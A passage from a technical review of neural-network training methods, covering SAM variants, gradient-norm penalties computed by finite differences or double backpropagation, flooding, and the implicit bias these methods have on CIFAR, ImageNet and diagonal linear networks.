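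*SAMPa* keeps both gradients but computes them at the same time. Normally this is impossible, because SAM can't compute the gradient at the perturbed point until it knows the gradient at the current one. Xie and colleagues get around this with an auxiliary point $y$, a rough forecast of the next parameters:

$$\tilde\theta_t=\theta_t+\rho\frac{\nabla L(y_t)}{\lVert\nabla L(y_t)\rVert},\qquad y_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(y_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\tilde\theta_t).$$

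Both $\tilde\theta_t$ and $y_{t+1}$ follow from $\nabla L(y_t)$, so one processor can compute the gradient at $\tilde\theta_t$ while another computes the gradient at $y_{t+1}$. A version that also mixes a fifth of the gradient at $y_{t+1}$ into the update did slightly better than SAM, with 79.2% against 78.9% on average on CIFAR-100 and 77.4% against 77.3% on ImageNet. The method takes less time than SAM, but it does as much computation and needs a second processor.

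One can also use SAM less often. LookSAM recomputes the perturbation direction only periodically, and AE-SAM takes a SAM step only when the gradient norm suggests that the loss is locally sharp. Some schedules save SAM for the last part of training. Zhao and colleagues chose at random at each update, taking a SAM step with probability $p$ and an ordinary step otherwise, which requires $1+p$ gradient computations per update on average. With $p=0.6$, the test error was about the same as SAM's, with 40% fewer extra gradient computations. The best results came at around $p=0.8$, where a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 had an error of 19.6%, against 20.0% for full SAM and 20.8% for ordinary training.

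Zhao and colleagues point out that, on average, the mixture of steps acts like a penalty on the gradient norm with strength $p\rho$, where full SAM has strength $\rho$. Skipping a fifth of the SAM steps therefore weakens the penalty slightly without changing its form, and in these runs the weaker penalty worked at least as well.

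## Penalising the gradient norm with finite differences

To first order, SAM minimises the loss plus $\rho$ times the gradient norm. Gradient regularisation (GR) directly adds a penalty to the loss, usually on the squared gradient norm. Ordinary gradient descent already behaves as if its loss included a small penalty of this kind, which is one reason to try a larger one. The penalty's gradient involves the Hessian, and the method used to compute this gradient affects both the compute needed for training and the accuracy of the trained network.

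### The penalty hidden in gradient descent

Gradient descent moves the parameters in straight steps of $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With infinitely small steps, it would follow a smooth curve called gradient flow, along which the parameters move with velocity $-g$. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) compares the two paths using backward error analysis. Numerical analysts use this technique to find a modified equation whose exact solution passes through the points an approximate method reaches.

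Start at $\theta$ and follow gradient flow for a time $\eta$. The gradient changes at the rate $-Hg$ along the way, so the acceleration is $Hg$, and the flow ends at

$$\theta - \eta g + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}Hg + O(\eta^3).$$

Gradient descent ends at $\theta-\eta g$, without the second-order term. Now let the flow run on a modified loss instead:

$$\tilde L(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

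The gradient of $\lVert g\rVert^2$ is $2Hg$, so the velocity becomes $-g-\frac{\eta}{2}Hg$. Over time $\eta$, the second term moves the parameters by $-\frac{\eta^2}{2}Hg$, which cancels the acceleration term. Flow on the modified loss therefore ends where gradient descent does, up to an error of order $\eta^3$.

For example, if $L=w^2/2$, $w=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, one step of gradient descent moves $w$ to 0.9. Gradient flow on $L$ reaches 0.9048, and gradient flow on the modified loss reaches 0.9003.

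The penalty appears only when gradient descent is compared with gradient flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) therefore describes an experiment for recovering the coefficient numerically by comparing each gradient descent step with gradient flow over the same time. Comparing the step with $-\eta g$ would show no difference, because $-\eta g$ is the gradient descent step. The derivation also applies only to plain gradient descent. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) separately analyses Adam and RMSProp, which rescale each parameter's step.

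The hidden penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the local minima of $L$ are still local minima of $\tilde L$, and the penalty does not help training escape them. When many minima fit the data, it can still change which one training reaches. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that predicts $y$ as $abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are the parameters. With one training example, every pair with $ab=y/x$ has zero loss. The squared gradient length is $2x^2(a^2+b^2)L$, so the penalty favours paths on which $a^2+b^2$ is small. Those paths lead to flatter solutions, because the largest Hessian eigenvalue at a minimum is $x^2(a^2+b^2)$. For $x=y=1$, this eigenvalue is 2 at $a=b=1$ and about 16 at $a=4$, $b=1/4$. As expected, larger learning rates took gradient descent to minima with smaller $a^2+b^2$.

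Barrett and Dherin found the same pattern in networks they trained to classify handwritten digits. Networks trained with larger learning rates had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy, both measured when test accuracy peaked. This supports the theory but doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, since the learning rate affects training in other ways.

### Batches add a second penalty

In practice, people train on batches. Suppose one epoch has $K$ batches, with gradients $g_1,\dots,g_K$ and Hessians $H_1,\dots,H_K$. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out where the parameters end up after an epoch, averaged over all possible orders of the batches. Each step starts from a point that the earlier batches have already shifted. This produces a term $\eta^2H_jg_k$ for every pair in which batch $k$ comes before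 batch $j$. In a random order, that is the case half the time, so the average second-order term is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{j\neq k}H_jg_k=\frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big(K^2Hg-\sum_{k}H_kg_k\Big).$$

Gradient flow over the same total time $K\eta$ produces the first part but not the second. A penalty on the batch gradients supplies what is missing:

$$\tilde L = L+\frac{\eta}{4K}\sum_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2 = L+\frac{\eta}{4}\lVert g\rVert^2+\frac{\eta}{4K}\sum_k\lVert g_k-g\rVert^2.$$

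The last term penalises variation in the gradient between batches. For batches of $B$ examples it is roughly $\eta\,\mathrm{Tr}(V)/4B$, where $V$ is again the covariance of the gradients of single examples. SAM penalises the same quantity when it perturbs small groups separately. Halving the batch size roughly doubles the term, as does doubling the learning rate. Unlike the full-gradient penalty, it can be positive at a minimum of $L$, unless the network fits every example.

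The analysis assumes that $K\eta$ is small, which Smith and colleagues call "an extreme approximation". A common CIFAR-10 recipe takes 390 steps per epoch with a peak learning rate of 0.1, so $K\eta$ is 39. At such settings the formula indicates at best the direction of the effect. Still, when Smith and colleagues explicitly added the penalty to training with a small learning rate, it closed the test accuracy gap between small and larger learning rates.

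### Making the penalty explicit

Explicit GR adds the penalty with a strength $\gamma$ that the user chooses:

$$\tilde L(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

In a first test on CIFAR-10, Barrett and Dherin found that penalising the gradient norm raised a ResNet-18's test accuracy by more than 12%. For a gain that large, accuracy without the penalty must have been below 90%, while well-tuned networks of this type reach over 95%. The result therefore shows that the penalty can help, but not that it improves a good training recipe.

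Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, started from a strong training recipe and tested whether an explicit penalty could replace the noise from small batches. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the gradient of the whole training set at every step. The penalty was the squared gradient norm averaged over fixed blocks of the data, with the strength $\eta/4$ from the formula above. In the table, each row from the third onwards adds to the one before.

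| Training method | Passes through the data | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 300 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise similar settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipped to a length of at most 0.25 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Penalty on blocks of 128, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty on blocks of 32 instead | 3,000 | 95.68% |

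Longer training and clipping fixed the optimisation problems that caused most of the 20-point gap, and the penalty closed the rest. At the original learning rate, the penalty raised accuracy from 93.85% to 94.70%. Doubling the learning rate raised accuracy further with the penalty but slightly lowered it without the penalty. The same recipe also matched or beat SGD on two larger ResNets and a DenseNet. Computing SAM's perturbation from the full gradient did not work as a replacement for the penalty. In the same long training without clipping, accuracy averaged 68.8% and varied by 17.7 points between runs.

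Adding the penalty to SGD had no clear effect on accuracy, which was 95.81% with it and 95.70% without. This fits the idea that SGD already applies the penalty implicitly. The penalty was also weak, because its strength fell to zero with the learning rate during training.

If a larger learning rate implies a larger penalty, one might expect an explicit penalty to be just another way of raising the learning rate. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, show when this is true. On a quadratic loss with curvature $h$, two steps with learning rate $\eta$ and penalty strength $\gamma=\eta/2$ multiply the parameter by

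$$\left(1-\eta h-\tfrac12\eta^2h^2\right)^2=1-2\eta h+\eta^3h^3+\tfrac14\eta^4h^4.$$

One step with learning rate $2\eta$ and no penalty multiplies the parameter by $1-2\eta h$. At $\eta h=0.1$, the penalised and unpenalised factors are nearly equal, at 0.801 and 0.8. At $\eta h=1$ they are 0.25 and −1, so the penalised parameter shrinks while the unpenalised one jumps back and forth across the minimum. During real training $\eta h$ often comes close to 1 in many directions, so the penalised step is not interchangeable with an unpenalised step at learning rate $2\eta$.

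### Three ways to compute the penalty's gradient

Training with the penalty requires its gradient. Component $i$ of the gradient of $\frac12\lVert g\rVert^2$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac12\sum_j g_j^2=\sum_j\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial\theta_i}\,g_j=(Hg)_i,$$

so the full update direction is $g+\gamma Hg$. As with the term that SAM drops, training needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector, and there are several ways to compute it.

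Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, compared three of them. Double backpropagation computes $Hg$ exactly, by treating the gradient computation as one more function for the software to differentiate. Forward finite-difference GR (F-GR) takes a small step up the loss and measures how the gradient has changed. Backward finite-difference GR (B-GR) does the same with a step down:

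$$\Delta_F=\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon g)-g}{\varepsilon},\qquad \Delta_B=\frac{g-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon g)}{\varepsilon}.$$

In pseudocode, training with F-GR looks like this:

```
for each batch:
    g  = gradient of the batch loss at θ
    g2 = gradient of the batch loss at θ + ε·g
    r  = (g2 − g) / ε
    θ  = θ − η·(g + γ·r)
```

B-GR uses $\theta-\varepsilon g$ in the third line and reverses the subtraction in the fourth. Double backpropagation replaces those two lines:

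```
    g  = gradient of the batch loss at θ, keeping the record of the computation
    r  = gradient of ½·‖g‖² with respect to θ
```

Most of the computation is matrix multiplication. In a fully connected network with $D$ layers, an ordinary gradient takes about $3D$ multiplications: $D$ to compute the output, $D$ to send the error signal back through the layers and $D$ to turn those signals into weight gradients. F-GR computes two gradients, so it needs about $6D$. Double backpropagation computes one gradient and then differentiates through its $3D$ multiplications. Differentiating through each one takes two more, which adds $6D$ for a total of about $9D$. Double backpropagation also uses more memory, because it has to store the intermediate results of the first gradient computation.

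The measured difference in training time was larger than this count suggests. Karakida and colleagues found that an epoch with finite differences took less than half as long as one with double backpropagation on ResNets. In one of Geiping and colleagues' full-batch experiments, training took 3 hours 14 minutes with forward differences and 8 hours 40 minutes with automatic differentiation. An earlier paper, *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), penalised the gradient with respect to the input instead, and also replaced double backpropagation with finite differences. The speed-up was roughly 10% on networks for handwritten digits and 50% on networks for CIFAR-10.

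F-GR therefore needs less computation than double backpropagation but no less than SAM, since F-GR and SAM both compute two gradients per update. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) aims to reduce this computation by penalising the gradient norm of only a few layers, which it selects during training.

### When the three estimates differ

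Take the one-parameter loss $L=(w^2-1)^2/4$ at $w=2$. Its gradient is $w^3-w=6$ and its second derivative is $3w^2-1=11$, so the exact value of $Hg$ is 66. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the finite-difference methods evaluate the gradient at a distance of $0.05\times6=0.3$:

- F-GR evaluates it at 2.3, where it is 9.867, and gets $(9.867-6)/0.05\approx77.3$.
- B-GR evaluates it at 1.7, where it is 3.213, and gets $(6-3.213)/0.05\approx55.7$.

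The reason is that a finite difference averages the curvature along its step:

$$\Delta_F=\frac1\varepsilon\int_0^\varepsilon H(\theta+sg)\,g\,ds.$$

In this example the curvature increases uphill, so the forward estimate is too high and the backward estimate is too low. A central difference, which evaluates the gradient on both sides, gives 66.5. It is more accurate but needs a third gradient if training also uses $g$ itself.

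For a quadratic loss with Hessian $H$, the gradient at $\theta+\varepsilon g$ is exactly $g+\varepsilon Hg$. Subtracting $g$ and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives $Hg$ for any step size, forward or backward. A linear model with squared loss therefore trains identically under all three methods, and any difference between them in a real network must come from changes in the curvature of its loss.

### Results on CIFAR

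Karakida and colleagues found that F-GR worked better than the exact gradient, even though it only approximates that gradient to save computation. They trained networks with many combinations of penalty strength $\gamma$ and step size $\varepsilon$, running each combination five times. The table gives the highest average test accuracy for each method, in per cent.

| Network and data | F-GR | B-GR | Double backpropagation |
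|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 57.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 59.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, augmented | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 71.2 | 70.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100, augmented | 81.2 | 80.2 | 80.3 |

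F-GR beat the runner-up in every row by 0.2 to 0.9 points. Standard deviations were mostly 0.1 to 0.4, but about 0.5 for the ResNet-34, where F-GR's lead over double backpropagation could be noise.

The best forward steps were fairly large, with $\varepsilon$ around 0.1 for the fully connected network and the ResNet-18. Very small steps made the estimate numerically unstable, because the two gradients being subtracted are almost identical. F-GR at 0.1 also beat double backpropagation, which has no step size and so avoids this instability. The large step therefore seems useful in itself, and there is some theory about which solutions it favours.

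This comparison favours the finite-difference methods, because picking the best of more settings by test accuracy tends to give a higher result. On the WideResNet, F-GR was tried with 24 combinations of step size and nonzero penalty strength, while double backpropagation was tried with four penalty strengths. But B-GR was tried with the same 24 combinations and on average did little better than double backpropagation, so the extra settings probably account for only part of F-GR's lead.

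The absolute accuracies are also unremarkable. In the original SAM experiments, ordinary training of the same WideResNet on CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation reached 81.2%. The training recipes differ, so the comparison is not direct, but the table is better evidence for how to compute the penalty than for using it at all.

Geiping and colleagues saw almost no difference between the methods in preliminary runs. With a penalty a tenth as strong as in their main experiments, forward differences reached 94.20% and automatic differentiation 94.34%. In another setting, forward differences reached 94.70% and central differences 94.80%. Their finite-difference step always had length 0.01, short enough that the estimates should be close to the exact value. The two sets of results are compatible if F-GR's advantage depends on taking a large step.

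### SAM as a special case

The best settings for F-GR lay close to the line $\gamma=\varepsilon$. To see why this line matters, write $g'$ for the gradient at the shifted point $\theta+\varepsilon g$. The F-GR update direction is

$$g+\gamma\,\frac{g'-g}{\varepsilon}=\left(1-\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\right)g+\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,g'.$$

This is a mixture of the gradients at two points. When $\gamma=\varepsilon$, only $g'$ remains, which is SAM's update. If $\varepsilon$ is also constant, this is the simplified SAM that perturbs by $\rho g$. Standard SAM requires both $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ to equal $\rho/\lVert g\rVert$ at every step.

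The identity is exact for any step size, whereas SAM approximately minimises $L+\rho\lVert g\rVert$ only for a small radius. SAM equals F-GR with a particular finite step, and a finite step can give quite a different result from the exact penalty, as in the quartic example.

Standard SAM corresponds to a penalty $\lambda\lVert g\rVert$ on the unsquared norm, whose gradient is $\lambda Hg/\lVert g\rVert$. The effect of this penalty relative to the loss gradient grows near a minimum, as the bowl example showed for SAM. With a squared penalty, the relative effect stays constant for a given curvature.

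Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, used this unsquared penalty. They estimated its gradient with a forward step of fixed length $r$, which gives the update

$$(1-\alpha)\,g+\alpha\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta+r\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda}{r}.$$

Ordinary training is the case $\alpha=0$ and SAM is the case $\alpha=1$. SAM therefore ties $r$, which determines where to measure the second gradient, to $\lambda$, which determines how strongly to penalise the gradient norm. Zhao and colleagues tuned them separately and got the best results with $\alpha$ around 0.7 or 0.8. The table gives some of their test error rates.

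| Task and network | Ordinary training | SAM | Penalty with tuned $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 with batch normalisation | 5.74% | 5.24% | 4.88% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 18.99% | 16.53% | 16.02% |
| CIFAR-100, small vision transformer (ViT-S16) | 38.43% | 37.98% | 37.32% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.64% | 23.16% | 22.87% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 21.97% | 21.02% | 20.53% |

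On the CIFAR tasks, Zhao and colleagues first chose the radius for SAM and then tried nine further values of $\alpha$, so they tuned their method more than they tuned SAM. The ImageNet results are more convincing because they tried only two values, 0.7 and 0.8, with the radius fixed at 0.05. Their method beat SAM by 0.3 to 0.5 points in both ImageNet rows, with no extra compute. This fits the result that randomly skipping a fifth of the SAM steps worked slightly better than taking them all.

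Values of $\alpha$ outside 0 to 1 did badly. Negative values reward large gradients, and training never converged. With $\alpha$ above 1, the gradient norm eventually collapsed towards zero, and test error rose as it did. At $\alpha=2$ this happened almost immediately.

A low gradient norm is therefore not enough for a good solution. The gradient is zero at peaks and saddle points as well as at minima, and a penalty on its norm doesn't distinguish between them. The loss $(w^2-1)^2/4$ from the earlier example has a peak at $w=0$. Adding a small unsquared penalty $\lambda\lvert g\rvert$ turns that peak into a local minimum, and gradient descent will settle there if it comes within about $\lambda$ of it. Something similar may have happened to these networks.

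### Flooding alternates between the same two steps

Flooding is a training method that prevents the training loss from staying below a chosen level $b$. Above that level it takes ordinary gradient steps, and below it the steps reverse direction:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(L(\theta_t)-b\big)\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Its inventors found that it worked better than stopping training early and reached flat minima. They conjectured that the parameters move randomly once the loss is near $b$, and that this helps them find flat regions. Karakida and colleagues showed that the movement has a definite direction.

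Suppose the loss at $\theta_t$ is just below $b$. Flooding steps up to $\theta_t+\eta g$. If the loss there is above $b$, the next step goes down, using the gradient $g'$ at the new point. Together the two steps give

$$\theta_{t+2}=\theta_t+\eta g-\eta g'=\theta_t-\eta^2\,\frac{g'-g}{\eta}.$$

The fraction is the F-GR estimate with $\varepsilon=\eta$. Each pair of steps therefore lowers the gradient penalty with strength $\gamma=\eta$, while the contributions of the loss cancel. For a quadratic loss with curvature $h$, each pair multiplies the parameter by $(1+\eta h)(1-\eta h)=1-\eta^2h^2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a pair of steps shrinks a parameter by 1% if its curvature is 1 and by 25% if its curvature is 5.

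If the loss starts above $b$ and the first step goes down, the same calculation gives B-GR. When training alternates between up and down steps, one can group them either way, so describing flooding as only the forward version is an oversimplification.

A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 behaved as this predicts. With $b=0.05$, the loss neared the flood level around the tenth epoch, and the gradient norm then started to fall. Larger initial learning rates led to smaller final gradient norms, consistent with $\gamma=\eta$. Without flooding, the gradient norm ended near zero regardless of the learning rate. The derivation covers full-batch training in which the loss crosses $b$ at every step, so it describes real flooding runs only approximately.

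### Why exact penalties depend on the activation function

SAM works with most networks, but penalties that use the exact Hessian-vector product have a mixed record. Dauphin and colleagues trace this to a part of the Hessian that theorists often ignore. For one training example, let $z$ be the network's outputs and $J$ their derivatives with respect to the parameters. The Hessian of the loss $\ell$ is then

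$$H=J^\top\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial z^2}J+\sum_k\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_k}\nabla^2_\theta z_k.$$

The first part, called the Gauss-Newton matrix, comes from approximating the network as a linear function of its parameters. The second part, which Dauphin and colleagues call the nonlinear modelling error, contains the network's own curvature. It is zero if the network fits the data perfectly, but it can be important earlier in training.

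This second part depends heavily on the second derivative of the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. ReLU, a common choice, outputs $\max(0,x)$. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and is constant everywhere else, so its second derivative is zero except at the jump, where software also sets it to zero. Double backpropagation therefore ignores the effect of a unit switching on or off. GELU, a smooth alternative, has a nonzero second derivative over a wide range of inputs.

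For example, suppose a loss has slope 1 below $w=1$ and slope 3 above it. At $w=0.95$ the second derivative is zero, so an exact penalty has no effect. F-GR with $\varepsilon=0.1$ also evaluates the gradient at 1.05, and the resulting finite difference, $(3-1)/0.1=20$, pushes the parameter away from the steeper region.

Dauphin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with GELU and with ReLU, and both versions reached 76.8% accuracy without a penalty. An exact penalty on the unsquared gradient norm raised accuracy with GELU, up to a strength of about 0.1, but lowered it with ReLU. SAM worked with both. Because SAM computes its second gradient some distance from the current weights, it can pick up changes that occur when units switch on or off between the two points.

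ReLU and GELU differ in other ways, so the researchers also changed the second derivative on its own. They kept ReLU's output and first derivative but replaced its second derivative in the software with a smooth bump around zero. With the exact penalty, this network did nearly as well as the GELU one. When they instead set GELU's second derivative to zero, performance fell to about the level of ReLU. Ordinary training never uses these second derivatives, so the changes could affect only the penalty. This is strong evidence that the missing curvature caused the failure, at least for this network and dataset.

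This does not mean that one should penalise the second part of the Hessian itself. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights during training approximately penalises the trace of the whole Hessian, but it improved accuracy little, and penalising that trace directly did no better. Penalising only the trace of the Gauss-Newton part improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.6%. For a classifier, that trace equals the average squared gradient norm when the labels are drawn from the network's own predictions, so this is also a gradient penalty. Its update still uses the network's curvature, but the penalty no longer applies to that curvature itself.

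These results may partly explain why F-GR beat double backpropagation on CIFAR, since Karakida and colleagues used ReLU in their fully connected network and ResNet-18. A test with GELU would show how much of the advantage remains when double backpropagation includes the curvature it misses with ReLU. Some would probably remain, because B-GR also steps across the points where ReLU units switch, yet it did no better than double backpropagation on either ResNet.

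## Which solutions these methods select

Like the implicit penalty in gradient descent, an explicit gradient penalty is zero wherever a network with squared loss fits its training data perfectly. It therefore can't favour one perfect fit over another, and can affect which one training reaches only by changing the path training takes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion make the same point about the simplified SAM that perturbs by $\rho g$. At a perfect fit its perturbation has length zero, so training stops there just as ordinary training would. They therefore attribute any difference in test error to implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach one kind of solution among many that fit the data equally well.

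Standard SAM does not settle at a minimum, because its perturbation keeps its full length however small the gradient gets. The methods that do settle are easier to start with.

### A network with sparse and spread-out solutions

Karakida and colleagues analysed GR on a diagonal linear network, a model simple enough to solve on paper. It predicts $y$ as $\sum_i\beta_i x_i$, where each coefficient comes from two parameters:

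$$\beta_i = w_{+,i}^2 - w_{-,i}^2.$$

The prediction is linear in the input but not in the parameters, so the curvature of the loss changes during training, and the different ways of computing the penalty can lead to different solutions. Both parameters start at the same value $\alpha_i$, so every coefficient starts at zero.

Let $r_j$ be the prediction error on example $j$, and let $b_i=\frac1n\sum_j x_i^{(j)}r_j$ measure how strongly feature $i$ correlates with the errors. With the loss $\frac{1}{4n}\sum_j r_j^2$, the gradients with respect to $w_{+,i}$ and $w_{-,i}$ are $b_iw_{+,i}$ and $-b_iw_{-,i}$. Under gradient flow, one parameter grows at the same relative rate as the other shrinks, so their product stays at $\alpha_i^2$.

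If there are more features than examples, many coefficient vectors fit the data. Earlier work showed that gradient flow reaches the one that minimises

$$\phi_\alpha(\beta)=\sum_i\alpha_i^2\,q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha_i^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac z2.$$

For small $z$, $q$ is close to $z^2/4$, and for large positive $z$ it grows like $z\log z$, which is nearly a straight line. So a large starting scale $\alpha$ leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients (the L2 solution). A very small $\alpha$ leads close to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values (the L1 solution), which tends to be sparse, with most coefficients at zero.

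For example, take a single training example with $x=(1,2)$ and $y=2$. Every pair with $\beta_1+2\beta_2=2$ fits it. The L2 solution is $(0.4, 0.8)$ and the L1 solution is $(0, 1)$. Gradient flow ends at these points:

| Starting scale $\alpha$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Researchers call the large-scale case the lazy regime, because the parameters barely move relative to their starting size and the network behaves much like a linear model. The small-scale case is the rich regime, in which the network learns which features matter. If only a few features affect $y$, the sparse solutions of the rich regime usually generalise better.

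### How the gradient penalty changes the starting scale

With the penalty added, the product $w_{+,i}w_{-,i}$ is no longer constant. F-GR takes its second gradient at a point a step $\varepsilon$ up the loss. Write $b_i^*$ for the correlation at that point. Putting both gradients into the update, with penalty strength $\gamma$, gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\big(w_{+,i}w_{-,i}\big)=-2\gamma\,b_i\,b_i^*.$$

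The product now shrinks whenever $b_i$ and $b_i^*$ have the same sign. Training ends where gradient flow without a penalty would have ended if it had started from a smaller scale. Karakida and colleagues expanded this scale in powers of $\varepsilon$:

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{GR},i}=\alpha_i\exp\!\big(-\gamma(c_{0,i}+\varepsilon c_{1,i}+\varepsilon^2c_{2,i})+O(\gamma^2)\big),$$

$$c_{0,i}=\int_0^\infty b_i(t)^2\,dt,\qquad c_{1,i}=\tfrac12\,b_i(0)^2.$$

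The term $c_0$ adds up the squared correlation over all of training. It is never negative, and it is the only term left when double backpropagation computes the penalty exactly, so exact GR also lowers the scale.

The term $c_1$ depends only on the errors at the start of training. To see where it comes from, note that a small step up the loss roughly undoes the most recent stretch of gradient flow, so $b_i^*(t)\approx b_i(t-\varepsilon)$. F-GR in effect multiplies the current correlation by a slightly older one, which is usually larger because the errors shrink as training goes on. Over the whole of training the difference from exact GR is

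$$-\varepsilon\int_0^\infty b_i\,\frac{db_i}{dt}\,dt=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,b_i(0)^2.$$

B-GR uses a negative $\varepsilon$, so it multiplies by a slightly later correlation. With a small backward step, the same quantity weakens the pull towards the rich regime but does not reverse it. Karakida and colleagues also derived a lower bound on B-GR's scale that rises with step length, which suggests that longer backward steps favour the lazy regime.

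The sign of $c_2$ is not fixed, but in their experiments the term was negative. In the two-feature example with $\alpha=0.1$, the bracket for the first feature works out at about

$$1.77+2.00\,\varepsilon-2.40\,\varepsilon^2.$$

A forward step of 0.1 raises it from 1.77 to 1.95, and a backward step of the same size lowers it to 1.55. The forward step helps most at about 0.42, and beyond roughly 0.84 it does worse than no step. The negative term arises because a long uphill step also enlarges the coefficients and so moves them towards their targets. The errors at the shifted point therefore grow less than expected from the step length.

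A lower scale reliably leads to sparsity only if the scale falls by a similar factor for every feature. In the two-feature example, the second feature, which the sparse solution relies on, has a bracket four times as large, so it loses more of its starting scale. With $\gamma=0.02$ and the exact penalty, $\beta_1$ ends at 0.104, which is slightly less sparse than the 0.097 reached without the penalty. The theorem gives the scale of each feature correctly, but the formula doesn't fully support reading it as a general preference for sparse solutions.

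### The sparse-regression experiment

Karakida and colleagues trained the network on synthetic data with 100 features and 50 examples, where only a few features had nonzero true coefficients. They used $\gamma=0.02$, stopped when the training loss fell below $10^{-8}$ and averaged the results over 40 runs.

As the forward step grew, the effective scale fell at first, the solutions became sparser and the test loss improved. The largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training also fell. With still longer forward steps, the scale slowly rose again, as expected when $c_2$ is negative, and training eventually diverged. Longer backward steps raised both the scale and the test loss. Across different values of $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, test loss closely followed the effective scale. The best settings were not on the line $\gamma=\varepsilon$ that corresponds to SAM, although they were close to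 it in the paper's CIFAR experiments.

The data probably suited the method. Every feature had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, so early in training all the features correlated with the errors to a similar degree, which should have kept the reduction in scale fairly even. Following an earlier study, Karakida and colleagues chose these values to keep the parameters from growing too large.

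The theorem assumes that the length of the parameter vector stays below a limit that doesn't depend on $\gamma$ or $\varepsilon$, that training reaches a perfect fit, and that the training loss added up over time stays bounded, which rules out very slow convergence. The proof also requires a small $\gamma$ and infinitely small learning steps. Because the theorem assumes convergence, it can't be used to predict when a long forward step will make training diverge.

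On real networks the evidence is indirect. The fairly large forward steps that worked best on CIFAR fit the same pattern.

### SAM on the same network

Simplified SAM is F-GR with $\gamma=\varepsilon=\rho$. For a small radius $\rho$, the terms with $c_1$ and $c_2$ are of order $\rho^2$ or smaller, so the formula above reduces to $\alpha_i\exp(-\rho c_{0,i})$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already derived SAM's implicit bias on this network. They proved that full-batch SAM generalises better than gradient descent on a class of sparse regression problems, and that computing a separate perturbation for each example improves generalisation further.

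The calculation with the product of the two parameters shows where the extra benefit comes from. Full-batch SAM first averages a feature's correlation with the error over all examples and then squares it. With a separate perturbation for each example, the squaring comes first:

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_jx_i^{(j)}r_j\Big)^2\quad\text{becomes}\quad\frac1n\sum_j\big(x_i^{(j)}r_j\big)^2.$$

An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the scale falls at least as fast for every feature. If 50 examples contributed terms of equal size and random sign, the average of squares would be about 50 times the square of the average. This is the diagonal network's version of the penalty on disagreement between examples that Luo and colleagues derived for SAM in general.

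Random perturbations also affect which solution is selected. *Training Diagonal Linear Networks with Stochastic Sharpness-Aware Minimization* proves that adding small Gaussian noise to the parameters balances the weights, which gives the smallest Hessian trace of any weights that produce the same coefficients. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion gained little from random perturbations on CIFAR, so a bias found in diagonal linear networks need not matter much in a deep network.

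### Standard SAM keeps moving along the valley

*Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (Si and Yun, 2023) compares training paths on the loss $(xy-1)^2$. Its minima form the curve $xy=1$, and the flattest one with positive $x$ and $y$ is at $(1,1)$. Gradient descent and simplified SAM both stopped close to where they first reached the curve. Standard SAM, which normalises the gradient, moved along the curve towards $(1,1)$.

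The bowl with curvatures 10 and 1 helps explain this. The radius is again 0.05 and the learning rate 0.01. If training reaches $x=0.0026$ with $y$ almost zero, SAM perturbs $x$ to 0.0526, where the gradient is 0.526, and the update moves $x$ to about −0.0026. The next update moves it back, so $x$ keeps bouncing across the bottom while $y$ shrinks by about 3% per step. The gradient therefore ends up pointing almost entirely in the steepest direction.

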